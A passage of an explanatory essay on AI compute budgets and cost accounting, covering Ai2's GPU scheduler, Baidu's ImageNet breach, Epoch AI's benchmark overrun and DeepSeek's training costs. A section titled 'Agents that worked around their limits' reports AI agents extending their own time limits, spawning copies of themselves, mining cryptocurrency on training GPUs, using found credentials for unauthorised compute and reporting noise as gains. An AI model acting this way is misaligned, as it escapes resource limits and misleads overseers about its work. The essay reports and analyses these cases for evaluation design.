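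Some researchers also kept idle jobs on GPUs so that they could connect to them later, which Ai2 calls "squatting". This was understandable, because the queue was too slow for a researcher with a bug to fix. But an idle job counts towards occupancy just like a real one. Ai2 cites an older example from a 2011 paper by Ghodsi and colleagues, in which a search company gave users dedicated machines if they could guarantee high utilisation. Users responded by adding infinite loops to their code, much as some University of Florida users ran fake workloads to keep their GPUs.

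Protected jobs also caused trouble when a machine needed repair. On-call engineers spent most of their response time negotiating with job owners over when to shut the jobs down.

At first Ai2 tightened control over who could set a high priority. It then gave important projects their own GPUs, but these sat idle whenever a project had nothing ready to run, while other teams waited. So in 2026 it replaced the priority system with budgets of GPU time.

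### Time budgets, fair shares and time slices

Managers at Ai2 now decide in advance what percentage of the cluster's time each programme should get, and the managers below them divide that share among projects and researchers. Park's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the Ai2 post, reproduces the post's example. Program A gets 70% of the cluster and Project A1 gets half of that, so A1 is assured of 35% however many other projects are in the queue. On a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, that would be 252,000 of the 720,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month.

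Setting a budget in GPU time also keeps price changes from being counted as overruns. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports, using figures from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose by 60% in a year. In the earlier worked example, $28.8 million bought 14.4 million GPU-hours at $2 an hour. After a 60% rise it would buy only 9 million, and a team that used exactly its planned hours would be $17.3 million over a budget set in money.

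The budgets feed into a fair-share scheduler, which compares what each project has received with what it was due and favours those that are behind. Nvidia explains that such a scheduler needs a record of past use. If it considers only current use, one of two teams with equal entitlements can run job after job while the other's job waits indefinitely. With a record, the scheduler can lower the ranking of the team that has recently had more. In Nvidia's version, this affects only capacity beyond a team's guaranteed quota.

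Ai2 combines fair shares with time-slicing. Each job gets a guaranteed minimum running time, after which the scheduler can interrupt it and give its GPUs to another job. This limits how long anyone can hold a GPU when someone else has a stronger claim to it. It also helps with repairs, because a job on a faulty machine now stops running there automatically at the end of its minimum time.

A team that has used up its budget can still run jobs, but they lose their protection from preemption, so the limit is a soft quota. Such a job is an overrun in the strict sense, but a fairly harmless one, because the scheduler can take the chips back when a funded job needs them. Ai2 used to give protection without charging anyone's budget, but a parked job now counts against the budget of the person who parked it. The University of Chicago's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy* uses a similar incentive on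 its research cluster, where the default type of job uses the least of a user's fair share but can lose its GPU after a five-minute grace period.

Deadlines are harder to handle this way. A team that needs extra chips in the last week before a release can run unprotected jobs, which may be interrupted, or ask its manager for a larger share, which has to come out of another project's. If the fair-share scheduler counts past use, the team's heavy use in the weeks before a deadline may lower its ranking just when it most needs spare capacity. In 2022, Ai2's researchers could also "burst to the cloud to meet deadlines", according to *Introducing Ai2’s Beaker* (Guerquin, 2022), a post about the institute's system for running experiments. Renting chips from a cloud company eases the queue but brings a usage bill like Amazon's.

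### What changed in thirty days

Park reports that during a 30-day trial, Ai2's teams received 98% of the GPU time the institute had promised them. The worst-served of 15 team allocations got 90%. Before the change, one in ten debugging jobs waited two hours or more for a GPU. Afterwards, one in ten waited 30 seconds or more. Repairs that needed an engineer fell by 74%.

Occupancy was 98% both before and after the old scheduler was replaced, even though some researchers had been parking empty jobs on the cluster and had much less reason to after the change. A director who looked only at that high figure would have had no reason to replace the scheduler.

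The share of promised compute time that teams actually receive is a more useful number, but few organisations publish it. OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets might have provided a similar figure for its safety team, which would have settled much of the argument over how much compute the team received.

Some things got worse. Researchers who work interactively on a GPU are now protected for at most eight hours. Large jobs also wait longer because free GPUs are scattered in small groups, a problem Ai2 is still investigating. That could be a serious drawback for an organisation with a release date, since its final training run is likely to be its largest job. The results come from the team that built the scheduler, cover one month at one institute, and don't measure whether more valuable research got done, which was the purpose of the change. The shorter wait for debugging is the most convincing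 result, because the drop is far too large to be ordinary monthly variation. It also removes the main reason for squatting.

Kafonek and Dorsey report that lending out idle chips raised GPU utilisation at Runway by over 20 percentage points, but Ai2's clusters were already almost fully occupied and had little idle time to lend. *GFS* (2025) describes a scheduler at Alibaba that forecasts how many GPUs each tenant will need and adjusts the quota for low-priority jobs to match. It reduced the rate at which those jobs lost their chips by 33% and their waiting time by 44%. The paper estimates the benefit at about $460,000 a month on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs.

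Ai2 considers precise forecasts impossible for research because future demand depends on the results of experiments nobody has run yet. Both may be right for their own users. Regular commercial work can follow patterns that a model can learn, but one surprising result might change what a research team wants to run next week.

### Engineers who must justify their GPUs

The New York Times reported on 23 November 2026 that Elon Musk had asked SpaceX's AI engineers to justify their GPU use and warned that they could be fired for wasting GPUs, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). He reportedly cared more about the revenue from each GPU than about scores on AI tests. In August he had renamed a group chat with hundreds of engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete".

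Musk replied on X that the newspaper was posting the obvious as news, and did not explicitly dispute the report about the group chat. IBTimes UK could not independently verify the internal messages.

He has a commercial reason to worry about waste. SpaceX rents computing capacity to rivals, including Anthropic, which reportedly pays about $3.1 billion a month, so it might have rented out a GPU that an engineer leaves idle. Asking people what they need the chips for can also reveal problems that a scheduler can't detect, such as an experiment that another team has already done.

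But the threat of dismissal makes the answers less reliable. Many experiments fail, and an engineer whose experiment has failed has a strong reason to call it essential. An engineer who finds a costly mistake may keep quiet about it, and an overrun can then go unnoticed for five months. Revenue per GPU is also a poor guide for research, because an experiment for next year's model earns nothing today. If managers apply that measure strictly, engineers will probably describe their research as product work.

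Ai2 also relies on managers, but they set the budgets before the jobs exist. A researcher there who wastes GPU time has less of it left, whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. Projects still have disputes over compute, but these now happen in the meeting where managers set the shares. Such disputes can become bitter. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a prominent AI researcher, and less than two years later he told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He soon left for OpenAI, Hindustan Times reports.

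### What a scheduler's records can prove

A scheduler assigns the GPUs, so its log is good evidence of which account reserved which ones and when. In the earlier worked example, the log would show the overrun and the date the team passed its limit. It can also show whether the extra hours were on protected GPUs or on borrowed ones that the scheduler could have taken back. A manager could hardly claim that the run had kept to its allocation, unless someone had altered the log or part of the work had run elsewhere.

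The name on the account is slightly weaker evidence, because colleagues may share credits, as they did at Google Brain.

Evidence about a job's purpose is much weaker, because it usually comes from the person who launched the job. Ai2's *Source code for olmo_core.launch.beaker* shows the settings a researcher can choose when launching a job with one of the institute's tools, including the number of machines, the GPUs on each machine, the budget and a description. By default, the tool leaves the description blank and names the task "train". A researcher who used it to hold GPUs with an empty job and kept the defaults would create a record of a training task on eight GPUs.

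The budget label has the same weakness. If a team charged pre-training to a safety-testing budget, the log would record more safety testing. The size of the job might reveal the diversion, since few safety tests need 10,000 chips for weeks. A smaller diversion would look normal, so to detect it someone would have to compare the label with the code the job ran, as some have proposed for outside audits. Even that can fail when the same code serves both safety research and the next product.

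The log doesn't include work done outside the cluster, such as Amazon's calls to Claude or jobs on the cloud chips that Ai2's researchers rented before deadlines. That work would appear on the provider's invoice, which is probably the better record, since the provider has no reason to leave anything out.

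## Fixed limits in contests and in research done by AI agents

A company can renegotiate a team's compute budget halfway through a project, and the work may be just as good. In a contest or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems), the limit is part of the result, because readers can learn little from the scores about who is better if one competitor used four times as much compute as another. The best-known breach of such a limit dates from 2015 and didn't involve training compute.

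### Baidu's 200 submissions

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In the contest built on it, programs sorted 100,000 test images into 1,000 categories. In the early 2010s, the contest was probably the most closely watched measure of progress in image recognition. Teams uploaded their program's answers to a test server and got back an error rate. According to the upload page, they could make at most two submissions per week.

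On 11 May 2015 the Chinese search company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, lower than Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%, according to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015). Three weeks later the organisers of the ImageNet contest reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015 (ImageNet, 2015). The team made more than 40 of them within five days in March. A team that kept to the limit of two a week could have made about 48 in the whole period.

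It is not entirely clear how the organisers found out. In a first notice on 19 May, which didn't name Baidu, they wrote that someone had brought the matter to their attention. In their letter of 2 June, they wrote that they had noticed the irregularities themselves on 14 May. Perhaps a tip led them to check the server's records. Someone had to work out that the accounts belonged to the same team, since checking them one at a time would probably not have been enough. 200 submissions spread evenly over 30 accounts is fewer than seven each in 24 weeks, and even the burst in March would come to one or two per account.

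The organisers told Baidu's researchers that their results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked them not to submit to the server or enter the contest for 12 months. BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* (2015) and other reports called this a ban, but the organisers worded it as a request in their letter.

Baidu first apologised for a "mistake", in a message signed by Ren Wu, who led the team. About a week after the organisers' letter, it announced that an internal inquiry had found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. Baidu dismissed him, and VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* confirmed that it was Wu. The company also introduced training sessions and a scientific advisory panel for its engineers.

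Wu denied cheating. He told AIwire that the upload page said "you", so the limit applied to each person and his paper's five authors could have submitted about 260 times. The wording was loose, and the contest should have written "your team" if it meant that. But five people submitting twice a week makes ten submissions a week, and Wu admitted that the team had twice exceeded that. His reading also doesn't explain why there were 30 accounts rather than five.

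The organisers rationed only access to the test server. Baidu trained its system on its own supercomputer, which it could use as much as it liked. The case is still relevant to compute overruns because it shows what a competitor gains by exceeding a quota that everyone else respects. According to the organisers, such a team can submit many nearly identical programs and report the luckiest result, and it can use the test results to decide what to build next.

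The gain from luck is easy to estimate. On a test of 100,000 images, an error rate near 4.6% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.046 \times 0.954}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.00066,$$

or about 0.07 percentage points. If a team submitted 200 equally good programs and luck affected each one independently, the best would look about 0.18 points better than it really was. With the permitted 48 submissions, it would still look about 0.15 points better. The excess submissions would therefore add only about 0.03 points in this way, and Baidu led Google by 0.22. The true figure is probably even smaller, because similar programs tend to fail on the same images.

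So if the breach mattered much, it was probably through the other route. A team that sees the test results 200 times can gradually fit its whole method to those images, and no simple formula limits how much it can gain by doing so. The organisers also made the 12-month request for this reason. Deleting the surplus submissions would not have removed what the team had learned from them, and the organisers worried about any later system built on the same work.

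### Five open problems and a $220,000 bill

The research institute Epoch AI exceeded its own limit in a test and disclosed the details when it published the results in September 2026. The test consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An AI model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. In the official run, a model gets one attempt per conjecture and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours.

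Epoch AI tested five models on the 68 problems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 and one for $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five problems across all attempts, at a cost of over $220,000, compared with "roughly $20,000" for the official run.

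The smaller figure matches the limit, since 68 attempts at $300 each come to at most $20,400. But the official run cost more than that. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so Epoch AI metered it at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in a footnote to *FrontierMath Erdős* that attempts which hit the $300 limit had really spent between $545 and $572. Sixty-five attempts failed at that price and the three that found a solution cost $870 together, so the run must have cost between about $36,300 and $38,100. The "roughly $20,000" is close both to what the faulty meter would have shown and to what the run would have cost if the limit had worked.

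The third solution in that run disproved the oldest conjecture in the set, which Erdős posed in 1931. It cost $405 at the correct prices, which was over the limit. Epoch AI handled the overrun well. It recalculated the cost of every attempt from its token counts, counted only solutions within the limit towards the official score, which would otherwise have been three out of 68, and listed this one with its price among the additional results.

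The correction can't fix everything, because the tool that showed Astra its remaining budget also used the wrong prices. When the model had really spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a model with the right information might have paced its work differently. It could have hurried and solved a third conjecture within the limit, or failed to solve one of the two it did solve.

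The $220,000 covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. The paper's counts imply about 199 finished attempts, at an average of roughly $1,100 each. The total seems to cover only Astra, not the other four models, and as a compute figure it leaves out the salaries of the people who prepared the test. Adamczewski and Bloom exclude attempts that crashed before reaching a verdict from their counts, but it isn't clear whether the total includes the cost of those attempts.

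With the individual prices, which the paper also lists, a reader can calculate several other totals for the same work.

| Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $1,586 | The cheapest successful attempt on each of the five solved conjectures |
| $4,566 | All 14 successful attempts |
| $20,400 | The official run, if every attempt had stopped at $300 |
| About $36,300 to $38,100 | The official run at Astra's actual prices |
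| Over $220,000 | All attempts |

A company could accurately announce that its model had solved five open problems for under $1,600 while leaving out more than 99% of the spending. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics, that "successes are announced and failures are not". Epoch AI built the test partly because companies had disclosed so little about how many attempts their own mathematical results took.

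Extra attempts do less harm here than they did on ImageNet. Baidu's extra submissions could make a program look more accurate than it was, but a proof that passes the Lean checker is valid no matter how many attempts failed before it. Repeated attempts can still distort the success rate and the price. If Epoch AI had published "5 of 68" as Astra's score, readers would have compared it with the scores of models that had one attempt at $300.

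Others have since solved more of the problems. By 29 October 2026 the total had reached 17. Many of the 17 were in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the page that tracks the results, lists outside solutions separately and doesn't add them to any model's score.

### Scores at three budgets

A benchmark can avoid part of this problem by testing each model at several limits. Induction Labs did so in FrontierML, a set of 21 long machine-learning tasks that it published on 13 October 2026. An agent works for 12 hours on an ordinary computer without GPUs and gets $10, $50 or $200 to spend on compute and data. The evaluators then score its work on tests it hasn't seen. In 28% of runs the agent acted as a small AI developer, training a model from scratch or adding newly trained parts to an existing one.

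EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 with the smallest budget, $10, 52.4 with $50 and 58.8 with $200. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 25.5 with $10 and 29.6 with $200. Opus gained 13.4 points from the twentyfold increase in budget, and Kimi gained 4.1.

Opus gained about three points each time its budget doubled. If that trend continued a little further, claiming a $200 limit but spending $400 would add about three points to its score, which could easily change the ranking of two closely matched models. Kimi would gain about one point from the same overrun. An undeclared overrun therefore favours the models that make the best use of extra money, and nobody could correct for it without knowing how much was spent and how the score changes with spending.

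(In November the start-up Synthetic Sciences released a different test that is also called FrontierML, with 25 tasks and access to H100s, as described in Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). Its scores use another scale, and the two sets shouldn't be compared.)

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar effect across several benchmarks. On software tasks, success rates rose by about 25% when the institute raised the limit from one million tokens to ten million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. No model could solve one cyber-attack exercise, which takes a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. On medical questions, raising the limit above the standard budget made no difference. A low limit can make an agent look less able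 than it is, so evaluators have good reason to test at higher limits, as long as they publish them.

The choice of limit can also affect how agents rank. Bespoke Labs, a company that ran agents on 29 machine-learning research tasks for 24 hours, found that the ranking changed with the length of the period it looked at. Prime Intellect, another AI company, compared agents at equal hours, equal numbers of experiments and equal output tokens, and the same two models led each time, but it warns that its results vary a lot from run to run. A team might therefore be able to pick the winner on some benchmarks, but not others, by choosing which comparison to publish.

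### Agents that worked around their limits

In the Baidu case, a person gave the order to exceed the limit. An AI agent running the experiments may try to exceed it without anyone asking.

An early example comes from *The AI Scientist* (2024), a paper by Chris Lu and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities. Their system used language models to propose research ideas, write code, run experiments and draft a paper. The researchers limited how long each experiment could run. When some experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to extend it instead of making its code faster. In another case it kept starting new copies of its own process until a person had to intervene.

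It would be an exaggeration to call this dishonest. Raising a time limit is one way to get rid of a timeout error, and the models may have treated the limit as just another setting in the code. A human engineer might reasonably do the same on a personal computer. The practical mistake was to put the limit where the agent could edit it. Lu and colleagues recommended isolating such systems more strictly, and later evaluators have mostly done so.

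ROME is a more serious case because real training hardware was put to another use. ROME is an agent model that a team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, trained by having it attempt tasks with software tools. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the incident. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged network activity from the training servers for breaking security rules, and some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected an ordinary security fault or an outside attacker.

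The alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The engineers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent used its tools. The agent had used GPUs assigned to its own training for mining. Its instructions did not include this, and the developers concluded that the behaviour had emerged during training.

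This is a diversion in the strict sense, although no person decided on it. The scheduler's log would have shown a training job running on its assigned GPUs. The team discovered the mining because a separate system recorded activity that the agent's work shouldn't have produced. A GPU-hour total taken from the scheduler would have counted the mining as training, so an honest engineer could have reported a false figure.

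The account comes only from the developers, and outsiders can't easily rule out another explanation, such as mining software already present in one of the training tasks. But Alibaba had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing story about its own model, and matching the alerts to particular episodes is better evidence than the alerts alone. No figure for the lost GPU time seems to be public, so the incident could have cost a few dollars or a good deal more.

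### How often agents break the rules

By 2026, many evaluations had agents train or improve a model within fixed limits. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) sets a maximum runtime and an amount of GPU memory for each of seven research problems taken from machine-learning competitions. PostTrainBench, discussed in Clark's *ImportAI 449* (2026), tests whether agents can take over post-training. Its paper describes a limit of ten hours on one H100 and reports that agents sometimes used access credentials they had found to generate training data on an outside service without permission. Timing the H100 would not capture this extra compute from outside the allocation.

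Published rates for such breaches are hard to find, partly because a well-built limit prevents overruns and leaves only failed attempts. If the evaluator's machine stops the job at ten hours, the only trace of an agent that tried to continue is in a long transcript. Someone has to read the transcripts and decide what counts, since asking for more time is different from trying to switch off the timer. ROME and The AI Scientist show that agents can do this, but they provide almost no evidence of how common it is.

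Agents can also report inflated gains while staying within every limit. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave six models up to $10,000 each per run to speed up the training of a small language model. This budget covered both the experiments and the cost of running the agent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR checked their gains and found they were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

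Noise has much the same effect here as it did on ImageNet. Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, so an agent that tries a hundred variations and keeps the best will usually find one that looks better, and an agent with more compute can try more of them. METR dealt with this by verifying apparent gains before accepting them. An evaluator that does this also needs to use its own compute budget for the repeat runs, since an agent that has to use its own has a reason to skip them.

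### Scoring a run that goes over

Suppose an agent has 12 hours to train a model, but a faulty timer lets it continue for 15. The model would have scored 50 at hour 12 and scores 54 at hour 15. Publishing 54 credits the agent for three hours of training that its competitors didn't have. Publishing 50 is fairer, but it requires a copy of the model saved at hour 12. Giving the run a zero would punish the agent for the evaluator's mistake.

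Even 50 may be slightly wrong, because of the same problem that affected Astra's run. An agent that expects 15 hours might spend the first ten on experiments and leave the final training until later, so its model at hour 12 would be worse than if it had known the real deadline. The cleanest solution is to run the test again with a working timer. Epoch AI chose to keep its run rather than discard it, which is understandable when one run costs over $36,000, and it published the flaw so that readers could judge for themselves.

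ImageNet's organisers could not have scored Baidu in this way. Each of Astra's attempts was separate and had its own record of tokens, so Epoch AI could remove the excess from one attempt without touching the others. Baidu's submissions influenced one another, and the surplus tests had helped to shape every version of the system except perhaps one from the very start. When a team has learned from compute or test access it wasn't supposed to have, the evaluator can only mark the result as not comparable or test the system on new data.

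A deliberate breach needs a stricter rule than a faulty timer does. If an agent tampers with its limit and still gets a score for what it had at hour 12, it loses nothing by trying, and developers who train their agents on similar tests would be rewarding the attempt whenever it succeeds. Scoring the run zero removes that incentive, but it also hides how capable the agent is, which people who use benchmarks to judge risk need to know. The evaluator can give the run a zero in the ranking and publish the unofficial score beside it, with the hours and money the agent used.

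## DeepSeek-V3 and the cost figure that covered only the final run

Epoch AI listed the cost of its failed attempts as well as its successful ones. AI companies seldom do this, and the best-known cost figure in the field covers only one successful run. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that matched the leading American ones on many of DeepSeek's own tests, and put its training cost at $5.576 million. In January it released R1, which works through problems step by step before answering. Investors around the world then dumped technology stocks because they worried that cheap models would threaten Nvidia and other AI leaders, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

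### Where the $5.576 million comes from

DeepSeek gives the calculation in the introduction to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens, and V3 read 14.8 trillion, which makes 2.664 million GPU-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

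$$(2{,}664{,}000 + 119{,}000 + 5{,}000) \times 2 = 5{,}576{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

DeepSeek calls the machines "our cluster", so it may have paid no rent. It says the cost figure covers "only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs that remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes.

The reported GPU-hours are plausible because they don't imply extraordinary efficiency. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. At six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over the reported GPU-hours, that works out to about 343 trillion useful operations per second per chip, or 35% of the H100's 16-bit peak. The H800 has the same peak, since Nvidia mainly slowed the links between chips. DeepSeek did much of the work in an 8-bit format with twice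 the peak, so its true utilisation was lower than 35%.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result with its own formulas, about 2.5 million GPU-hours compared with the reported 2.8 million. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper compute. Both checks rely on what DeepSeek disclosed. Anyone can download V3 and confirm its size, but outsiders must trust DeepSeek's figure for the number of training tokens.

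### From one run to the cost of a model

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (February 2025) says V3 was apparently trained in two months for about $5.6 million, which is accurate. It also says this is one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, which would put those models at about $280 million each. The ratio means little unless the $280 million also covers a single run at rental prices. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares the $5.6 million with $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4. Neither comparison mentions that DeepSeek's figure excludes research costs.

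A fairer comparison still favours DeepSeek. Doubling Cottier and colleagues' loss-of-value estimate for GPT-4 gives a rough rental cost of $80 million. V3's final run cost about one-fourteenth of that. Part of the saving came from newer chips, since GPT-4 was almost two years older.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026), which presents an AI system for checking factual claims, includes an example of the opposite mistake. The system labels the $5.6 million "a community-derived estimate" that DeepSeek never reported, although DeepSeek printed it in a table. Its verdict was still correct, because the claim it was checking also gave the GPU-hours as 2,788 million instead of 2.788 million.

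DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 was accurate but narrow in scope, and the company stated right beside it that experiments were excluded. It could have been more careful in the abstract, which gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for the model's "full training" without mentioning the exclusion, though the abstract contains no dollar figure. The misreporting about experiments came from people who presented $5.6 million as the cost of developing V3, probably through carelessness in most cases. The compute that went into V3's teacher models is harder to judge, because DeepSeek's list of exclusions doesn't mention it.

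### What V3 learned from R1

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A reasoning model like R1 learns through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a huge number of problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This uses a lot of compute because most attempts are wasted. Once the teacher can solve the problems, the student can learn from its worked solutions with a fraction of the compute.

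DeepSeek says that to create training data for V3, it had an internal version of R1 solve problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The solutions were accurate but often too long and badly formatted, so for each domain DeepSeek trained a separate expert model to combine R1's checking and reflection with a more concise style. The experts generated many solutions, and DeepSeek trained V3 on the good ones. For tasks such as creative writing, an older model, V2.5, wrote the responses and people checked them.

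When DeepSeek tried the same kind of distillation on V2.5, the model's scores rose from 74.6 to 83.2 on a set of mathematics problems and from 31.1 to 37.4 on a coding test. Its answers to the mathematics problems also became about twice as long, which makes the model more expensive to run.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use V3 as their main example of a "distillation loophole", in which a developer spends heavily on a teacher model, trains a cheap student on its outputs, and reports only the student's cost. They argue that the $6 million figure makes the project look far cheaper than it was because it excludes the compute used for R1. To address this, one of the seven accounting principles they propose is to count everything the developer spent upstream of the final system.

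The 5,000 GPU-hours listed for post-training can't include R1, since they amount to less than two and a half hours on DeepSeek's cluster. They may not even cover the domain expert models, each of which went through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

But the order in which DeepSeek built the models weakens the claim that the missing cost was large. DeepSeek built the released R1 on V3's original design, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. R1 started from V3-Base, the model after pre-training but before post-training, and DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 as a teacher when turning V3-Base into the finished V3. If that teacher also started from V3-Base, the $5.576 million already includes the most expensive part of its training, and adding R1's full cost would count the pre-training twice.

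DeepSeek doesn't say which model the internal teacher started from. If it was an older model, part of that model's cost also went into developing V3. But V2.5, for example, was already a product in its own right, so it isn't obvious how much of its cost to count toward V3.

### R1's price, published eight months later

DeepSeek first published a training cost for R1 in September 2025, in material accompanying a peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*. The figure was $294,000. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained R1-Zero, an earlier version, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, trained R1 itself on 512 H800s for about 80 hours, and used 5,000 GPU-hours to create training data. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, which matches the published cost at $2 per GPU-hour.

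R1's published cost of $294,000 is 5% of the cost of V3's final run. If the internal teacher took about as much reinforcement learning as the released R1, including it would raise the total from $5.58 million to about $5.87 million. Casper and colleagues, who criticise its omission, wrote before DeepSeek had published R1's cost, so they couldn't have made this estimate. The $294,000 leaves out research such as DeepSeek's trials on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model. The cost of the expert models is also still unknown.

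The distillation loophole can matter much more when the teacher has its own pre-training than it did for V3 and R1, which shared one expensive base. Suppose a company spends $50 million on a large teacher, then distils it into a small model for $1 million. The company could truthfully announce a $1 million training run, but nobody could repeat the result for that amount without access to a similar teacher.

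DeepSeek listed distillation among the main contributions of the V3 report and described the method over several paragraphs. But the report's list of costs excluded from the figure omits the teacher models, and readers will reasonably assume that the list is complete. The omission is a labelling flaw, probably a minor one, and falls well short of concealment.

Some coverage soon misread the new figure too. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 came on top of the roughly $6 million already spent. But ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech’s* opened by saying that DeepSeek had created a leading model "on a pittance". It said this appeared to refute a 2024 projection by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that building a new model could one day cost over $100 billion. Amodei's projection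 was for building whole future models, while the $294,000 covered a late stage of training on a base model DeepSeek already had.

An Investing.com article, *DeepSeek says R1 model training cost only $294,000* (2025), reported that price alongside a run of 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that run would cost only about $82,000. The article left out the longer R1-Zero run, which accounts for most of the $294,000.

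### What DeepSeek may have spent in total

Estimates of the whole V3 project's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The wide range probably reflects different choices about what to count as much as disagreement over the facts.

If Cottier and colleagues' ratio of total compute to final-run compute (1.2 to 4) applied to DeepSeek-V3, the model would have needed $6.7 million to $22.3 million of compute in total at DeepSeek's assumed price, though DeepSeek could easily fall outside that range. An estimate in the hundreds of millions would have to include much more research, or salaries, or the purchase of the chips.

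The cost is much higher if it includes buying the chips. DeepSeek has acknowledged using 2,048 H800s for V3, 512 for R1 and an unstated number of A100s. The 512 may well be part of the 2,048, which is a minimum for what the company owned. At the roughly $42,000 a chip implied by CNBC's figures for Tesla's H100s, the V3 cluster alone would have cost about $86 million, though H800 prices may have differed. If the chips last four years, the 57 days that V3 occupied them would use up about $3.3 million of their value, plus electricity. DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour was therefore not obviously low, and the gap between $5.6 million and the outside estimates must come mostly from differences in what they include.

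Some newer evidence on failed runs concerns V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026. Insiders told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that the company had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, while it was adapting its systems to different chips. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), which translated the story, a failed run probably delayed V4 by months. The insiders also said that DeepSeek opened itself to outside investors in April 2026, partly because it needed money to train larger models. This evidence doesn't show what V3 cost, but it suggests that the cost of a successful run would be a misleading guide to the company's total spending.

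*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro, the larger version of the model, was trained on 33 trillion tokens and uses 49 billion connections for each token. The six-operation formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's pre-training. At V3's efficiency, that would take 7.9 million GPU-hours, or $15.7 million at $2 each. The true figure could be quite different, because V4 has a new design and its training was unstable. DeepSeek had to return to earlier checkpoints after sudden errors, and the formula doesn't count the discarded work.

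V4 also learned from more than ten specialist models that DeepSeek had trained for mathematics, coding and other fields. In the model card, a short form that describes the released model, DeepSeek (2026) entered "N/A" under model dependencies. That may be correct if the field covers only models that were already on the market, but it shows how easily a disclosure can omit teacher models. The card has no entry for training compute or cost. In September DeepSeek released a smaller model that can also process images, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) puts its training data at 45 trillion tokens.

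### A cost statement for V3

An itemised statement would have prevented most of the confusion. The one below uses DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour throughout, except for hardware.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost | Known for V3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | Yes |
| Final run: longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 | Yes |
| Final run: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | Yes, but not whether it includes data generation |
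| **Final run, total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** | **Yes** |
| Work repeated within the final run | 0 | $0 | Yes, on DeepSeek's word |
| Earlier runs that DeepSeek abandoned | ? | ? | No |
| Experiments and prior research | ? | ? | No; explicitly excluded |
| Teacher: internal R1 | perhaps 147,000 | perhaps $294,000 | No; figures are for the released R1 |
| Teachers: domain experts and V2.5 | ? | ? | No |
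| Hardware: 2,048 H800s | not applicable | perhaps $86 million to buy | Number of chips only |

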